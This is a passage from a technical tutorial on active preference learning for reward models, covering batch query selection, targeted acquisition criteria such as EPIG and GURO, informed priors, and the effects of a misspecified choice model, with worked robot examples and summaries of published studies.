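The main reason to choose comparisons in batches is to reduce waiting time. After each answer, a robot learner has to draw new posterior samples and search its candidates again while the person waits. If the reward is a neural network or a Gaussian process, the learner also has to refit it. With a batch, the learner does this work once for all the comparisons. In their 2024 study of batched robot comparisons, Biyik and colleagues add that several people can then answer at the same time, as long as they want roughly the same thing. A company with hundreds of annotators has little choice but to use batches, because a learner that asks for one comparison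 at a time would leave all but one of them idle.

### What a batch gives up

The learner must choose all the questions in a batch before seeing any of the answers. Suppose a person's preferred speed is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second, and they always pick the closer of two speeds. Each comparison then shows which side of the midpoint between the two speeds their preferred speed is on. A learner that asks ten questions one at a time can halve the range with every answer. If it asks all ten at once, the best it can do is space the midpoints evenly and learn which of eleven equal intervals contains the preferred speed.

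| Ten questions asked as | Information gained | Range that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 10 rounds of 1 | 10 bits | 0.01 m/s |
| 5 rounds of 2 | 7.9 bits | 0.04 m/s |
| 2 rounds of 5 | 5.2 bits | 0.28 m/s |
| 1 round of 10 | 3.5 bits | 0.91 m/s |

Batching does especially badly in this example because there is only one unknown. If the learner had to identify ten separate yes-or-no tastes, it could ask about each in one batch of ten and gain all 10 bits. Batching also loses less when answers are noisy. If each answer provides only a few hundredths of a bit, the belief hardly changes during the batch, so the best question at the end is nearly the same as at the start.

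### The joint information of a batch

For a batch of b queries, the expected information gain is the mutual information between all the answers together and θ:

EIG(batch) = H(y₁, …, y_b) − Σᵢ E_θ[ H(yᵢ | θ) ]

The noise terms add up because the answers are independent once θ is known. The predictive entropies don't, because the answers depend on the same unknown θ and the first tends to make the second more predictable.

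Take Q2, the plate-carrying query in which one movement is much faster and the other much safer, and ask it twice:

| Two answers to Q2 | Speed-lover | Clearance-lover | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, first | 90.7% | 0.2% | 45.5% |
| First, second | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Second, first | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Second, second | 0.2% | 90.7% | 45.5% |

The four averages have a joint entropy of 1.438 bits. The expected noise is about 0.275 bits per answer, or 0.551 bits for both, so the pair of answers gives 1.438 − 0.551 = 0.887 bits of information. Adding the single scores gives 1.449 bits, which is impossible because the learner started with only 1 bit of uncertainty. The sum is 0.562 bits higher than the pair's score because it counts the information shared by both answers twice.

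| Batch | Sum of single scores (bits) | Joint information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 and Q2 | 1.449 | 0.887 |
| Q2 and Q5 | 0.855 | 0.751 |
| Q2 and Q3 | 0.768 | 0.733 |
| Q3 and Q3 | 0.087 | 0.085 |

Asking Q2 a second time adds 0.162 bits to the information from the first answer, while asking Q5 instead adds only 0.026. After one answer to Q2, the learner's odds are about 20 to 1 in favour of one kind of person, and the main remaining risk is that the person answered by mistake. A second answer to Q2 can bring the odds back to even. No answer to Q5 changes them by more than a factor of eight, so Q5 can't reverse a wrong conclusion from the first answer.

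How much information a repeated question adds depends on the noise in the answers. If people never erred, the second answer would add nothing. Q3 is a near-tie whose answers are mostly noise, and asking it twice gives 97% of double its single score.

Repeating a comparison stops being the best choice when there is more to find out. With the three kinds of person from the previous section, who want speed, clearance or quiet, asking "fast or careful?" twice has a joint score of 0.739 bits. Asking "fast or careful?" and "fast or quiet?" has a joint score of 0.912 bits. The single scores add up to 0.966 bits for both batches, so choosing between them requires the joint score.

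The value of a repeat also assumes independent noise in each answer. A person who sees the same two movements again may remember their earlier answer and repeat it. If that always happened, the second answer would add no information, and Q5 would be the better question to pair with Q2. By the same arithmetic, repeating Q2 is still the better choice until a little over three-quarters of the second answers are copies of the first. Sending the repeat to another annotator with the same preferences avoids the problem.

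### Building a batch with BatchBALD

Scoring every possible batch is infeasible, since there are about 2 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose ten queries from a shortlist of 200. Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019) introduced *BatchBALD*, a greedy method that builds the batch one query at a time. They designed it for neural networks that classify images, but for comparisons it works as follows.

1. Draw k values of θ from the posterior and keep them for the whole batch.
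2. Choose the first query by ordinary BALD.
3. Make a table with one row for every possible pattern of answers to the queries chosen so far and one column for every sampled θ. Each cell holds the probability of that pattern under that θ.
4. For each remaining candidate, multiply the cells by the probabilities of its answers and average across the columns. This gives the probability of every longer pattern, and from these the joint entropy. Subtract the expected noise of all the queries, including the candidate.
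5. Add the candidate with the highest score, extend the table, and return to step 4 until the batch is full.

The learner has to use the same samples of θ for every query in the batch. If it drew new samples for each query, the answers would look independent and the joint score would reduce to the sum of the individual scores.

Each comparison doubles the number of possible answer patterns, so ten comparisons have 1,024 patterns and twenty have about a million. With images, which can have ten or more possible labels, the number grows much faster. Kirsch and colleagues therefore list all the patterns for roughly the first four images, then draw 10,000 random patterns and weight them. Within the same limit of 10,000 patterns, a learner that asks two-option questions could list every pattern for a batch of about 13. For batches that would need too much computation, Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov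 (2023) proposed a faster approximation, Large BatchBALD, in *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* and tested it on images and text.

The number of θ samples, k, also limits the estimated score. When the learner lists every answer pattern, the estimate can't exceed log₂ k bits, however many queries the batch contains. Some of the image experiments used 10 samples, which caps the score at 3.3 bits. A batch of ten comparisons can in principle provide 10 bits, so a preference learner needs more than 1,000 samples to raise the cap to that level.

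Kirsch and colleagues prove that the greedy batch has at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the information in the best batch of the same size, by the same argument as the guarantee for greedy sequences. They also argue that adding a query to a batch is never better than retraining on the earlier answers and then choosing. This is true on average, because the batch learner must choose the same next query whatever the earlier answers turn out to be, while the other learner can choose the best one for the answers it received. But their appendix gives a stronger inequality, in which a query's score never rises once the earlier answers are known. This fails unless the score is the same after every possible set of answers, because the score within a batch is the average of those scores, and some of them must be above the average if they differ.

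Their algorithm also removes each chosen query from the pool. From the five plate-carrying queries, it would pick Q2 and then Q5, for 0.751 bits, and could not pick the repeat that provides 0.887 bits. A designer who wants repeats can leave the chosen queries in the pool.

Kirsch and colleagues copied every training image of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and added slight random variation. The learner chose ten images per round. Picking the ten images with the highest BALD scores did worse than picking at random, because it used labels on copies of the same image. With four extra copies of each image, BALD needed 300 labels to reach 90% accuracy, while BatchBALD needed 100. On the ordinary dataset, the median number of labels needed for 95% accuracy was 250 for BALD and 200 for BatchBALD.

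BatchBALD in batches of ten performed almost as well as selecting one item at a time and retraining after every label. Kirsch and colleagues attributed a slight drop in performance at batches of 40 to sampling error in the score. These experiments used handwritten digits, whose labels are rarely in doubt, so labeling a copy of an image adds almost no information. People's preferences are noisier, which makes redundant comparisons less wasteful.

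### Cheaper methods for robot comparisons

Biyik and colleagues avoid joint scores altogether. Their learner starts from 500,000 random pairs of movements, scores each by its own information gain, and keeps the best 200. It then picks ten of these with a rule that favours variety. They describe each pair by the difference ψ between the two movements' features, and treat pairs with similar ψ as redundant. They compare five rules:

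| Rule | How it picks ten queries from the 200 |
|---|---|
| Greedy | Takes the ten highest single scores |
| Medoids | Sorts the queries into ten clusters and takes the most central member of each |
| Boundary medoids | Does the same, using only queries on the outer edge of the set |
| Successive elimination | Finds the two most similar queries, drops the one with the lower score, and repeats until ten remain |
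| Determinantal point process | Looks for the set that has the best combination of high scores and low similarity |

Their "greedy" rule is the sum of single scores, and should not be confused with BatchBALD's greedy method.

A determinantal point process is a probability distribution over sets that gives more weight to varied ones. The learner builds a matrix L whose entry for queries i and j is

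L_ij = q_i × S_ij × q_j, with S_ij = exp( −|ψ_i − ψ_j|² / (2σ²) )

where q is a query's information gain and σ sets how far apart two queries must be to count as different. The weight of a set is the determinant of the part of L that belongs to it. For two queries this is

q₁² q₂² (1 − S₁₂²)

The weight is largest when both queries are informative and their feature differences are far apart. Finding the set with the largest weight is NP-hard, so the learner adds queries one at a time, choosing the one that raises the determinant most.

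The formula gives zero weight to any batch that contains the same query twice, so it rules out repeating Q2 whatever the noise. Swapping a query's two options turns ψ into −ψ without changing what the learner can learn from the answer, but the formula treats the two versions as very different. For example, Q2 has ψ = (3, −3), and its swapped version, (−3, 3), is 8.5 units away, further than Q5 at 6.5. The clustering and elimination rules have the same problem, which ignoring the sign of ψ would fix.

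The shortlist can also limit variety. It keeps only the 200 queries with the best individual scores, 0.04% of the pool. If they all concern the same trade-off, no later step can recover the queries about others.

### Results in five simulated tasks

Biyik and colleagues tested the rules on a Fetch robot arm, a driving task, a robot that tosses an object, a lunar lander and a swimming robot. In each task, 100 simulated users with random reward weights answered six batches of ten comparisons, or nine batches for the lander. They measured how closely the estimated weights aligned with the true ones over the whole run. The determinantal point process did significantly better than every other method in all the tasks except the lander, where successive elimination came first. Boundary medoids, medoids and greedy followed in that order overall, and greedy was last or tied with medoids in every task.

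The simulated users never made mistakes, although the learner's model allowed for them. Repeating a question to such users gives no new information, so the test favors rules that require varied questions. It doesn't show whether those rules would also perform best with people who make mistakes.

A sixth method searched for the batch with the highest joint information by simulated annealing, a random search that accepts worse batches less often as it runs. It came third overall, behind successive elimination. This doesn't count against the joint criterion, because the search was limited to the running time of the slowest other rule. The study didn't try BatchBALD's way of building a batch, which looks computationally feasible here because ten comparisons have at most 1,024 answer patterns, and the learner already had 1,000 samples of θ and a shortlist of only 200.

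Batches saved a lot of time per question. The one-at-a-time learner averaged 36 seconds per question in the driving task and 146 seconds in the swimming task, and it was too slow to run at all in the Fetch task. The batch methods took about 3 to 4 seconds per question in every task. But the one-at-a-time learner designed new movements from scratch, while the batch learners chose from a ready-made pool. At 3 seconds per question, a batch of ten takes 30 seconds, so a learner that searched the same pool after each answer would probably need close to 30 seconds for every question.

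The difference in search also obscures how much performance is lost by batching. The one-at-a-time learner did poorly in the tossing and lander tasks because its search for new movements failed there. Biyik and colleagues acknowledge that it would beat the batches if it chose from the same pool, but they didn't run that comparison because of the computing time. They varied the batch size in the driving task and found the expected trade-off between the number of questions and the time each takes. They suggest starting with small batches and enlarging them, since the first answers change the learner's belief most.

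Ten people also answered 150 questions each in the driving and tossing tasks, in batches of ten. About 70 answers were enough to learn sensible driving, and about 100 to learn tossing. The learner scored queries by volume removal, not information gain, and the study had no rival method for comparison, so it shows only that batches can work with real people.

### Batch criteria from 2025 and 2026

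Recent work on language models mostly replaces joint entropy with the determinant of an information matrix, as in D-opt, the method of Shen and colleagues described earlier. The determinant correctly gives diminishing returns for repeated answers to the same comparison. For Q2, the Gaussian approximation gives 0.85 bits for one answer and 1.23 for two, though both figures are too high.

Their shortcut of scoring each pair separately loses part of this, because two identical pairs get the same score and the learner will normally take both. The past-aware version accounts for earlier batches but not for overlap within the current one. This may partly explain why D-opt did better with small batches, while the other methods showed no clear trend. They also mention sampling pairs in proportion to their scores, which would spread the choices out somewhat.

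Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, vary the batch size. Their learner collects pairs of movements without updating its reward estimate until the determinant of its information matrix has grown by a fixed factor. It then uses D-optimal design to choose which of the collected pairs to ask about, and people can answer these in parallel. In Gaussian terms, a batch ends when it contains a fixed number of bits. Later batches are longer because each question adds proportionally less. If the determinant has to double each time, 1,000 answers lead to about ten updates with one unknown weight and about a hundred with ten.

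Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, choose questions in rounds to predict the winner of every pair. Each round asks a planned set of questions, drops the pairs whose winner is now clear, and halves the size of the gaps to settle next. Adapting to earlier answers can greatly reduce the number of questions, as in their example with d separate features, all with weight 1 except one with a small weight ε. A rule based only on how uncertain each weight is needs on the order of d/ε² answers, because it spreads its questions evenly across the features. A rule that also accounts for which signs are still in doubt needs about d + 1/ε². With 20 features and ε = 0.1, that is roughly 2,000 answers against 120, ignoring constants and logarithms. A single large batch also has to spread its questions evenly, since the learner can't know beforehand which weight is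 small.

After the last round, their algorithm asks every earlier question again and fits the final reward to the new answers alone, because the confidence bound in their proof holds only for questions that the learner chose without seeing answers. This doubles the number of labels. A Bayesian learner that assumes its choice model is correct does not need to repeat questions, because Bayes' rule gives the same posterior whether or not earlier answers influenced the questions.

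With many annotators, a batch can also specify which annotator answers each question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats this as a joint design problem in which the learner scores each pair of comparison and annotator by Fisher information, posterior variance or expected information gain. The choice of annotator can matter as much as the choice of question. If one annotator has β = 1 and another has β = 0.5, Q2 provides 0.725 bits from the first and 0.315 from the second. According to the review, determinant criteria usually rest on a local approximation of the reward model, and researchers haven't fully studied how accurate this approximation is for deep networks.

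## What the information should be about

All the criteria so far measure information about the whole of θ. One bit about how a person weighs speed against clearance counts the same as one bit about a feature the robot will never encounter. This suits Lindley's case, where a scientist wants to know θ for its own sake, but a robot that carries plates needs only the part of θ that affects how it carries them.

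### Bits that change no decision

Suppose the plate-carrying robot will work in a single-floor flat. The designer wrote its features for houses in general, so the reward includes a weight for using the stairs. The learner assigns equal probability to the person liking and disliking a robot on the stairs, whatever their preferences about speed and clearance. It can show the person two simulated movements that differ only in whether the robot takes the stairs, with a reward gap of +5 for people who like this and −5 for people who don't.

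The stairs comparison has an expected information gain of 0.942 bits, while Q2, the best of the five plate-carrying queries, has 0.725. A learner that ranks questions by information gain therefore asks about the stairs first, although the answer can't affect anything the robot does in the flat. With ten such irrelevant preferences, it would ask ten useless questions before Q2.

With continuous weights, the learner never stops wasting questions on weights that don't matter. Once it has n answers about a weight, one more reduces that weight's entropy by about 1/(2n) nats, whether or not the weight matters. So if each question varies one feature, the learner spreads its questions about evenly over all the weights. When only 5 of 15 weights matter, about two-thirds of the person's answers are about the other ten.

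Information about weights that do matter can also be useless. If the flat has only two routes to the table, and the person prefers the faster one whenever their weight on speed is above 0.3, narrowing the estimate of that weight from between 0.6 and 0.8 to about 0.7 doesn't change the robot's route.

### Counting only differences in behaviour

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer define which differences count. The designer supplies an alignment metric f(θ, θ′), which is high when two rewards lead to similar behaviour. Ideally, the learner would ask the question that brings its reward closest to the true one under f. It doesn't know the true reward, so it measures how well samples from its own posterior would agree with each other after the answer:

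score(Q) = Σ_y E_{θ,θ′}[ p(y | θ) p(y | θ′) f(θ, θ′) ] / p(y)

Here θ and θ′ are independent draws from the current posterior. The two likelihood factors come from Bayes' rule, so the learner doesn't need to sample a new posterior for each possible answer. It has to compute f for every pair of samples (10,000 pairs for 100 samples), but f doesn't depend on the question, so the learner can reuse the same values for every candidate.

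In the flat example, let f be 0 if two people want the same movement and −1 if they want different ones. The score is then minus the probability that two sampled people want different movements. That probability starts at 50%. An answer to Q2 lowers it to 9%, while an answer about the stairs leaves it at 50%, so the learner asks Q2.

Ellis and colleagues show that plain information gain is the special case in which f is the logarithm of the posterior probability of θ. This f ignores θ′ and changes with the data, so it doesn't really compare two rewards, and they admit to stretching the notation. Their own experiments use three other metrics:

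| Metric | Two rewards align when |
|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | Each gives a high probability to the choices the other favours, on a set of comparisons |
| EPIC distance | They are close after removing differences that cannot change the best policy |
| ρ-projection | They give similar Boltzmann probabilities to a set of movements |

The comparisons or movements in the first and third metrics can come from the place where the robot will work, even if the person answers questions about a simulator.

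All three experiments used this freedom. Simulated users answered questions in one domain, and the learned reward then had to work in another. About 95% of their answers favoured the better option. In the first experiment, the reward was a weighted sum of 15 features, 10 of which had a different distribution in the target domain. In the second, the learner asked about movements of one robot arm to find out where a patient wanted a spoon held, and the reward then had to suit a different arm. The third used comments from two Reddit forums, one on veterinary questions and one on philosophy. The reward was a weighted sum of measures such as readability and sentiment, and the learner asked only about the veterinary comments.

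The new criterion beat plain information gain in all three domains, by up to 85% according to Ellis and colleagues. In the first experiment, each version did best on the metric it was designed for. In the Reddit experiment, the log-likelihood version eventually did best on the ρ-projection metric too. Ellis and colleagues suggest this may be a side effect of greedy selection.

It is less clear what caused these gains. In the first experiment, the ten altered features took values close to +1 or −1 in the target domain, so their means and variances were almost the same as before. This made the change of domain mild for a linear reward, and some of the improvement may have come from choosing questions by the same measure that graded the result. A test without a change of domain would have separated the two effects. None of the experiments had people answer the questions.

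Ellis and colleagues also prove that greedy selection achieves a fixed fraction of the best adaptive plan's improvement if the metric makes the objective adaptive submodular. They don't show that any of their three metrics meets this condition.

An earlier method by Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) also targets behaviour. It looks for the two plausible rewards for which mistaking one for the other would reduce performance most, and shows the person the best movement under each. This finds good movements faster than information gain does, but the learner must be able to find the best movement for any reward, which often takes a lot of computation.

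### Information about future answers

If the designer wants to predict people's choices, the information can be about those choices directly. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, call this criterion expected predictive information gain, or EPIG. For comparisons, the designer specifies a distribution of target queries Q*, the comparisons on which the reward will have to be right. With y* as the answer to a target query,

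EPIG(Q) = E_{Q*}[ H(y) + H(y*) − H(y, y*) ]

The learner can score a comparison by the mutual information between the answer it would get and the answer to a target query it wants to predict, averaged over target queries. The joint entropy comes from p(y, y*) = E_θ[ p(y | θ) p(y* | θ) ], which the learner can estimate from its usual posterior samples. The person never has to answer a target query.

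Suppose that every choice the robot will face in the flat resembles Q2. The table compares plain information gain with the two targeted criteria.

| Query | Expected information gain (bits) | Chance that two samples want different movements after the answer | EPIG for Q2 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs | 0.942 | 50% | 0 |
| Q2 | 0.725 | 9% | 0.562 |
| Q5 | 0.130 | 42% | 0.104 |
| Q3 | 0.044 | 47% | 0.036 |

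The 0.562 bits for Q2 is the information shared by two answers to Q2. That overlap was redundant in a batch, but here it is the goal, because one of the two answers represents a future answer.

Bickford Smith and colleagues show that maximising EPIG is equivalent to minimising the expected cross-entropy error on the target distribution, a common way to score predictions. In their extreme example of what BALD can do, a learner wants to predict a smooth function between 0 and 1 but measures it at M points far from that interval and from each other. With their settings, each measurement gives about half a bit, so the total information grows without limit as M increases. But the information about the function between 0 and 1 shrinks to zero.

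In their classification experiments, BALD became less accurate as the pool of candidates grew, and sometimes did worse than random selection, because a larger pool contains more obscure items and BALD favours them. EPIG often did considerably better than BALD, especially when much of the pool was irrelevant, and it still did better when the whole pool came from the target distribution. Removing irrelevant items beforehand does not fully solve the problem, because an unusual item can still reveal a lot about ordinary ones. None of these experiments involved preferences, but a pool of web text for training a reward model also contains obscure and irrelevant items.

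The target distribution can be the candidate pool if nothing better is available. It can also consist of items that no one is allowed to label. For example, a chatbot developer could draw target queries from private conversations and ask annotators only about public ones.

Averaging over single target answers has a drawback when the targets are near-ties. If every future comparison resembles Q3, an answer to Q2 gives only 0.036 bits about any one of them, since even a learner that knew the person perfectly couldn't predict a noisy choice. The same answer gives about 0.7 bits about a hundred such choices taken together. *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021), which traces EPIG back to a criterion that MacKay proposed in 1992, examines a joint version for this kind of target. It starts from the information about θ and discounts whatever is irrelevant to a given test set:

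I(y; θ) − I(y; θ | all the test answers)

### Putting items in order

Ordering a set of items correctly is a different aim again, because a close pair counts as much as an easy one. Bergström, Dubhashi and colleagues (2024), in *Active preference learning for ordering items in- and out-of-sample*, derive an upper bound on the share of pairs that a Bradley–Terry learner puts in the wrong order. The items have known features and the reward is linear in them. The main term of the bound depends on the pair with the largest value of

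p(1 − p) · √v

where p is the predicted probability of the first answer and v is the learner's variance about the gap. Their method, GURO, asks about that pair. A Bayesian version picks the pair whose predicted choice probability varies most across posterior samples, which is the ensemble spread discussed earlier under another name.

The square of this score is (p(1 − p))² v, while expected information gain is roughly proportional to p(1 − p) v. The extra factor of p(1 − p) gives near-ties more weight. A 90:10 pair needs 2.8 times the variance of a 50:50 pair to rank above it under information gain, but 7.7 times under GURO. Ranking by spread therefore undervalues clear-cut comparisons when the goal is to learn θ. Bergström and colleagues argue that the emphasis on near-ties is right for ordering, because the learner may need several answers about a noisy pair to get its order right.

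Bergström and colleagues first tested the methods on 200 chest X-rays, which the learner had to order by patient age. Simulated answers came from a logistic model fitted to the true ages. Over the 2,000 comparisons, BALD began about as fast as GURO but then levelled off at a higher error. They think this is because BALD avoids pairs on which annotators disagree. That is somewhat overstated, since BALD also prefers the pair closer to a tie when two pairs have equal variance.

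In a second test, the learner learned from only the younger half of 300 patients and then ordered the older half. GURO lost the least accuracy. Leaving out the factor p(1 − p) and selecting by √v alone did much worse than random selection on some problems.

The other three tests used existing human judgements about image distortion, the negativity of political advertisements and which of two people looked older. The learner could request only pairs that someone had judged, and a tenth of the judgements were held out for testing. GURO was never worse than the alternatives, but the choice of method mattered only modestly on the distorted images. When the reward used only the items' features, BALD levelled off at a higher error than both GURO and random selection. The gap was smaller when each item also had its own adjustable score, which lets the model correct errors that it can't correct from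 the features alone.

This is the strongest evidence here against plain information gain, because real people made the choices. But the features couldn't fully explain people's judgements in these datasets, so BALD may have levelled off partly because it relied on a model that was too simple. BALD also levelled off in the simulated X-ray test, where the model was correct.

### Finding the best few

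If the learner only has to find the best items, questions about the order of the rest are wasted. Conversely, Bergström and colleagues note that a method designed to find the best items can be arbitrarily bad at ordering all of them.

Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, study how to pick the best k candidates when evaluators can either compare two of them or give one a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A rating gives some information about the average quality of all the candidates, but that average doesn't affect which ones are best. A criterion that rewards any reduction in uncertainty will therefore favour ratings too much, a mistake they report making themselves.

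For example, suppose a learner knows little about the overall quality of two candidates, so their scores share a common part with a standard deviation of 3. Each score also has an individual part with a standard deviation of 1. If ratings and comparisons both follow a probit model with a noise level of 1, the expected gains are as follows:

| Question | Information about both scores (bits) | Information about the difference between them (bits) |
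|---|---|---|
| Rate the first candidate | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Compare the two | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Plain information gain selects the rating, which says almost nothing about which candidate is better.

Goldberger and Rudi's criterion uses a cut-off between the top k and the rest. The learner works out the expected amount by which each candidate in the current top k truly scores below the cut-off, and by which each of the others scores above it. It then asks for the evaluation that most reduces the total of these amounts per unit of cost. The cut-off moves up and down with the candidates' scores, so learning their average doesn't reduce the total. Expected value of information, which scores a question by how much its answer should improve the final selection, often gives every question a score of zero because no single yes-or-no answer can change the current top k. It works better near the end, so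 Goldberger and Rudi switch to it for the last evaluations. They report that the combined method clearly beats existing ones in simulation.

Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026), in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, look for a single best alternative. People answer with ratios, such as "twice as good", so each answer carries more information than a simple choice. Their rule, ALEC, re-ranks the alternatives after every answer, then compares the leader with the highest-ranked alternative it hasn't yet been compared with. A competing method, A-optimal design, instead minimises the total variance of all the estimated scores.

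The table shows how often each method identified the best of 15 alternatives in 1,000 simulated runs. Each run started with 15 comparisons, and the method then chose another 15 of the 105 possible pairs.

| Noise in the answers | Random | A-optimal | ALEC | All 105 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 74.2% | 77.5% | 82.1% | 85.5% |
| Medium | 61.4% | 60.6% | 68.2% | 76.1% |
| High | 43.8% | 47.9% | 56.0% | 67.5% |

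A-optimal design did well at ranking all the alternatives, but at medium noise it was no better than random questions at finding the winner. A-optimal design differs from information gain, though both are meant to estimate every score.

A decision target can also be used to decide when to stop asking questions. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek's learner stops when the estimated probability of losing more than 5% by choosing the current leader is at most 10%, or when it reaches a limit on the number of questions. This rule cut the number of questions chosen by the learner by 11% to 36%. Of the runs that stopped before the limit, at most 9.5% had a loss above 5%.

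### Aiming with the prior

A designer can also keep plain information gain as the criterion and change the learner's prior. Information gain is large only where the learner is uncertain, so widening the prior on some weights and narrowing it on others directs the questions toward the weights with the wider prior.

Merker, Walker and Bobu use this idea in *Asking Smarter Questions*. Their robot starts with demonstrations by a person who may have attended to some features and neglected others. Suppose someone shows the robot how to carry coffee, keeping the cup upright but paying no attention to how close it passes to people. If the robot assumes the person was trying to do well on every feature, it will conclude that they don't care about distance to people. Because this belief is confident as well as wrong, questions about distance will have little expected information gain, and the robot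 is unlikely to ask them.

An existing method by the same group sorts the features into those the demonstrations taught well, those they taught poorly and those that don't matter for the task. Merker and colleagues use this sorting to edit a Gaussian summary of the belief:

| Type of feature | Prior on its weight |
|---|---|
| Taught well | Keep the belief from the demonstrations |
| Taught poorly | Discard the belief and start flat |
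| Irrelevant | Concentrate near zero |

A language model judges ten times whether each feature is irrelevant. The more consistently it calls a feature irrelevant, the more tightly the prior on that feature's weight is concentrated near zero. Most of the learner's uncertainty is then about the poorly taught features, and it chooses questions by ordinary information gain.

One of the alternatives in their simulations was a restricted criterion that kept the unedited belief but counted only information about the poorly taught weights, averaging out the others as nuisance parameters. This changes what the learner asks about but leaves the misleading belief in place, so the learner still needs the first answers to correct it.

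The simulations used a robot arm in two scenes, one with a stove and one with a coffee cup. Each scene had four relevant features and four distractors. The demonstrations neglected one or two of the relevant features, which gave 20 combinations across the two scenes. Each combination ran with five random seeds. Merker and colleagues measured the true reward of the 20 movements with the highest learned reward.

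Averaged over all the combinations, the informed prior beat standard information gain by 13.0% after 5 questions and by 11.3% after 10. The largest gain was 30.8%, after 4 questions in the stove scene, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them. Learning was also faster with the informed prior than with the restricted criterion, although the paper shows that comparison only as curves. Only pushing irrelevant weights towards zero helped less than the full edit. Replacing the belief with a Gaussian without editing it did worse than the standard method, so most of the gain seems to come from discarding the misleading beliefs.

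The method depends on sorting the features correctly. If it wrongly discards a belief the robot had learned well from the demonstrations, the robot starts off worse and needs extra answers to recover.

### Telling people what to look at

Merker and colleagues also tested explanations, in which, before the questions, the robot tells the person which feature it is unsure about and asks them to focus on it. The learner then assumes that the answers depend only on that feature, so a pair of movements with the same value for it carries no information.

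In simulation, explanations helped at first but could hurt performance later. When the demonstrations had neglected one feature, performance with explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined. With two neglected features, explanations made little difference. When the learner kept the standard prior, it eventually performed worse with explanations than without them in all four settings, even if the explanations named exactly the right features.

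Answers about one feature don't show how to balance it against the others. The weight vector has a length of at most 1, so as the weight on the neglected feature grows, the rest must shrink. If it reaches 0.8, the other weights together can have a length of at most 0.6, even if the learner had estimated them well from the demonstrations. With the standard prior, the answers also never correct false beliefs about irrelevant features. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the explanation as the learner becomes more certain, but leave this for future work.

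Twelve people then tried all four combinations of prior and explanation in the coffee scene. Each combination involved two tasks of ten questions, one in which the robot had learned nothing useful about the laptop and one in which it had learned nothing useful about the person. The informed prior and the explanations each improved the learned reward significantly and by about the same amount, and using both improved it more.

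Explanations also made the questions feel easier and their purpose clearer, and average workload fell from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. The informed prior had no measurable effect on workload. People didn't significantly prefer any of the four versions. Some liked having a cue, while others wanted to balance the features themselves.

The study tested the method under favourable conditions. The robot received the correct sorting of the features, and a simulated demonstrator supplied the same flawed demonstrations for everyone. Participants answered according to a reward the researchers had assigned, instead of their own preferences. The study measured the result after ten questions, so it can't show whether the later decline in the simulations also happens with people.

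### The case for plain information gain

Plain information gain needs only the choice model and the current belief, but every targeted criterion needs something more. For Ellis and colleagues' criterion, this is a metric and usually examples from the deployment setting. For EPIG it is a target distribution, and for the informed prior it is a correct diagnosis of the demonstrations.

It also limits what any target can gain. If a future answer, a ranking or a best item depends on the person only through θ, then

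I(y; target) ≤ I(y; θ)

A question that gives little information about θ therefore gives little information about every such target, so plain information gain is useful for screening. If the best question so far gives 0.5 bits about the target, the learner can skip every candidate with an expected information gain about θ below 0.5 bits. But it shouldn't keep a fixed number of top-scoring questions, because questions about irrelevant features could fill the shortlist.

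The objection is also weaker for small linear rewards. Bickford Smith and colleagues point out that in linear models, learning the parameters usually improves predictions everywhere. A neural network can have many parameters that barely affect the predictions anyone needs. Some questions are still wasted if a linear reward has features that never vary where the robot works, but a designer who knows this can delete those features.

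A target can also be too narrow. According to *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025), EPIG reduces uncertainty over the test distribution but doesn't account for what an answer reveals about the model's hyperparameters, such as those that control how smooth a function is. A learner could then have little uncertainty about its target while using the wrong hyperparameters.

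The target may also change. If the person in the flat moves to a house with stairs, a learner that skipped the stairs question still gives even odds on whether they like the robot using the stairs, while the plain learner is already about 99% sure. If the person is still there to answer, the first learner can catch up with one question, as many as the plain learner wasted in the flat. A reward model may not be able to catch up if its developer has already stopped collecting labels.

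## When the assumed model of the chooser is wrong

An information score assumes that some value of θ, put through the learner's choice model, describes the person exactly. If none does, the learner will misread some of the answers. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) points out a further problem for an active learner, which uses the same model to choose the questions. A wrong model then determines which evidence the learner collects, and that evidence may never show that the model is wrong.

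### One reward for two considerations

Suppose the plate-carrying robot can move at speed 1, 2 or 4. The person wants to save time but also wants a short stopping distance, which grows with the square of the robot's speed. Their reward is 4 × speed − speed², which is 3 for the slow movement, 4 for the medium one and 0 for the fast one.

The designer included only speed, so the learner assumes the reward is θ × speed, where θ is equally likely to be +1 or −1. In this home, nine in ten choices are between slow and medium, and the rest are between slow and fast.

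| Comparison | Gap if θ = +1, θ = −1 | Expected information gain (bits) | Person's true gap | Person picks the faster movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium or slow | +1, −1 | 0.160 | +1 | 73% |
| Fast or slow | +3, −3 | 0.725 | −3 | 5% |

The learner asks about fast and slow, and the person picks slow 95% of the time, as the model predicts for θ = −1. Three such answers bring the odds to about 8,000 to 1 in favour of θ = −1. Whatever the odds, the fast-or-slow question scores higher than the medium-or-slow question, which tests the same two hypotheses with noisier answers, so the learner never asks about medium and slow. It moves slowly even though the person would prefer medium nine times out of ten, and all the answers it has collected fit its model.

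A learner that drew its questions at random from the choices in the home would eventually settle on θ = +1. This is the better answer, since it is wrong about the fast movement but right about the other nine-tenths of choices. Random selection is slow here, because the learner would need about 230 answers for a 95% chance of favouring θ = +1.

### What a wrong model converges to

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, explain why the two learners disagree. They prove that fitting a Bradley–Terry model finds the one that minimises

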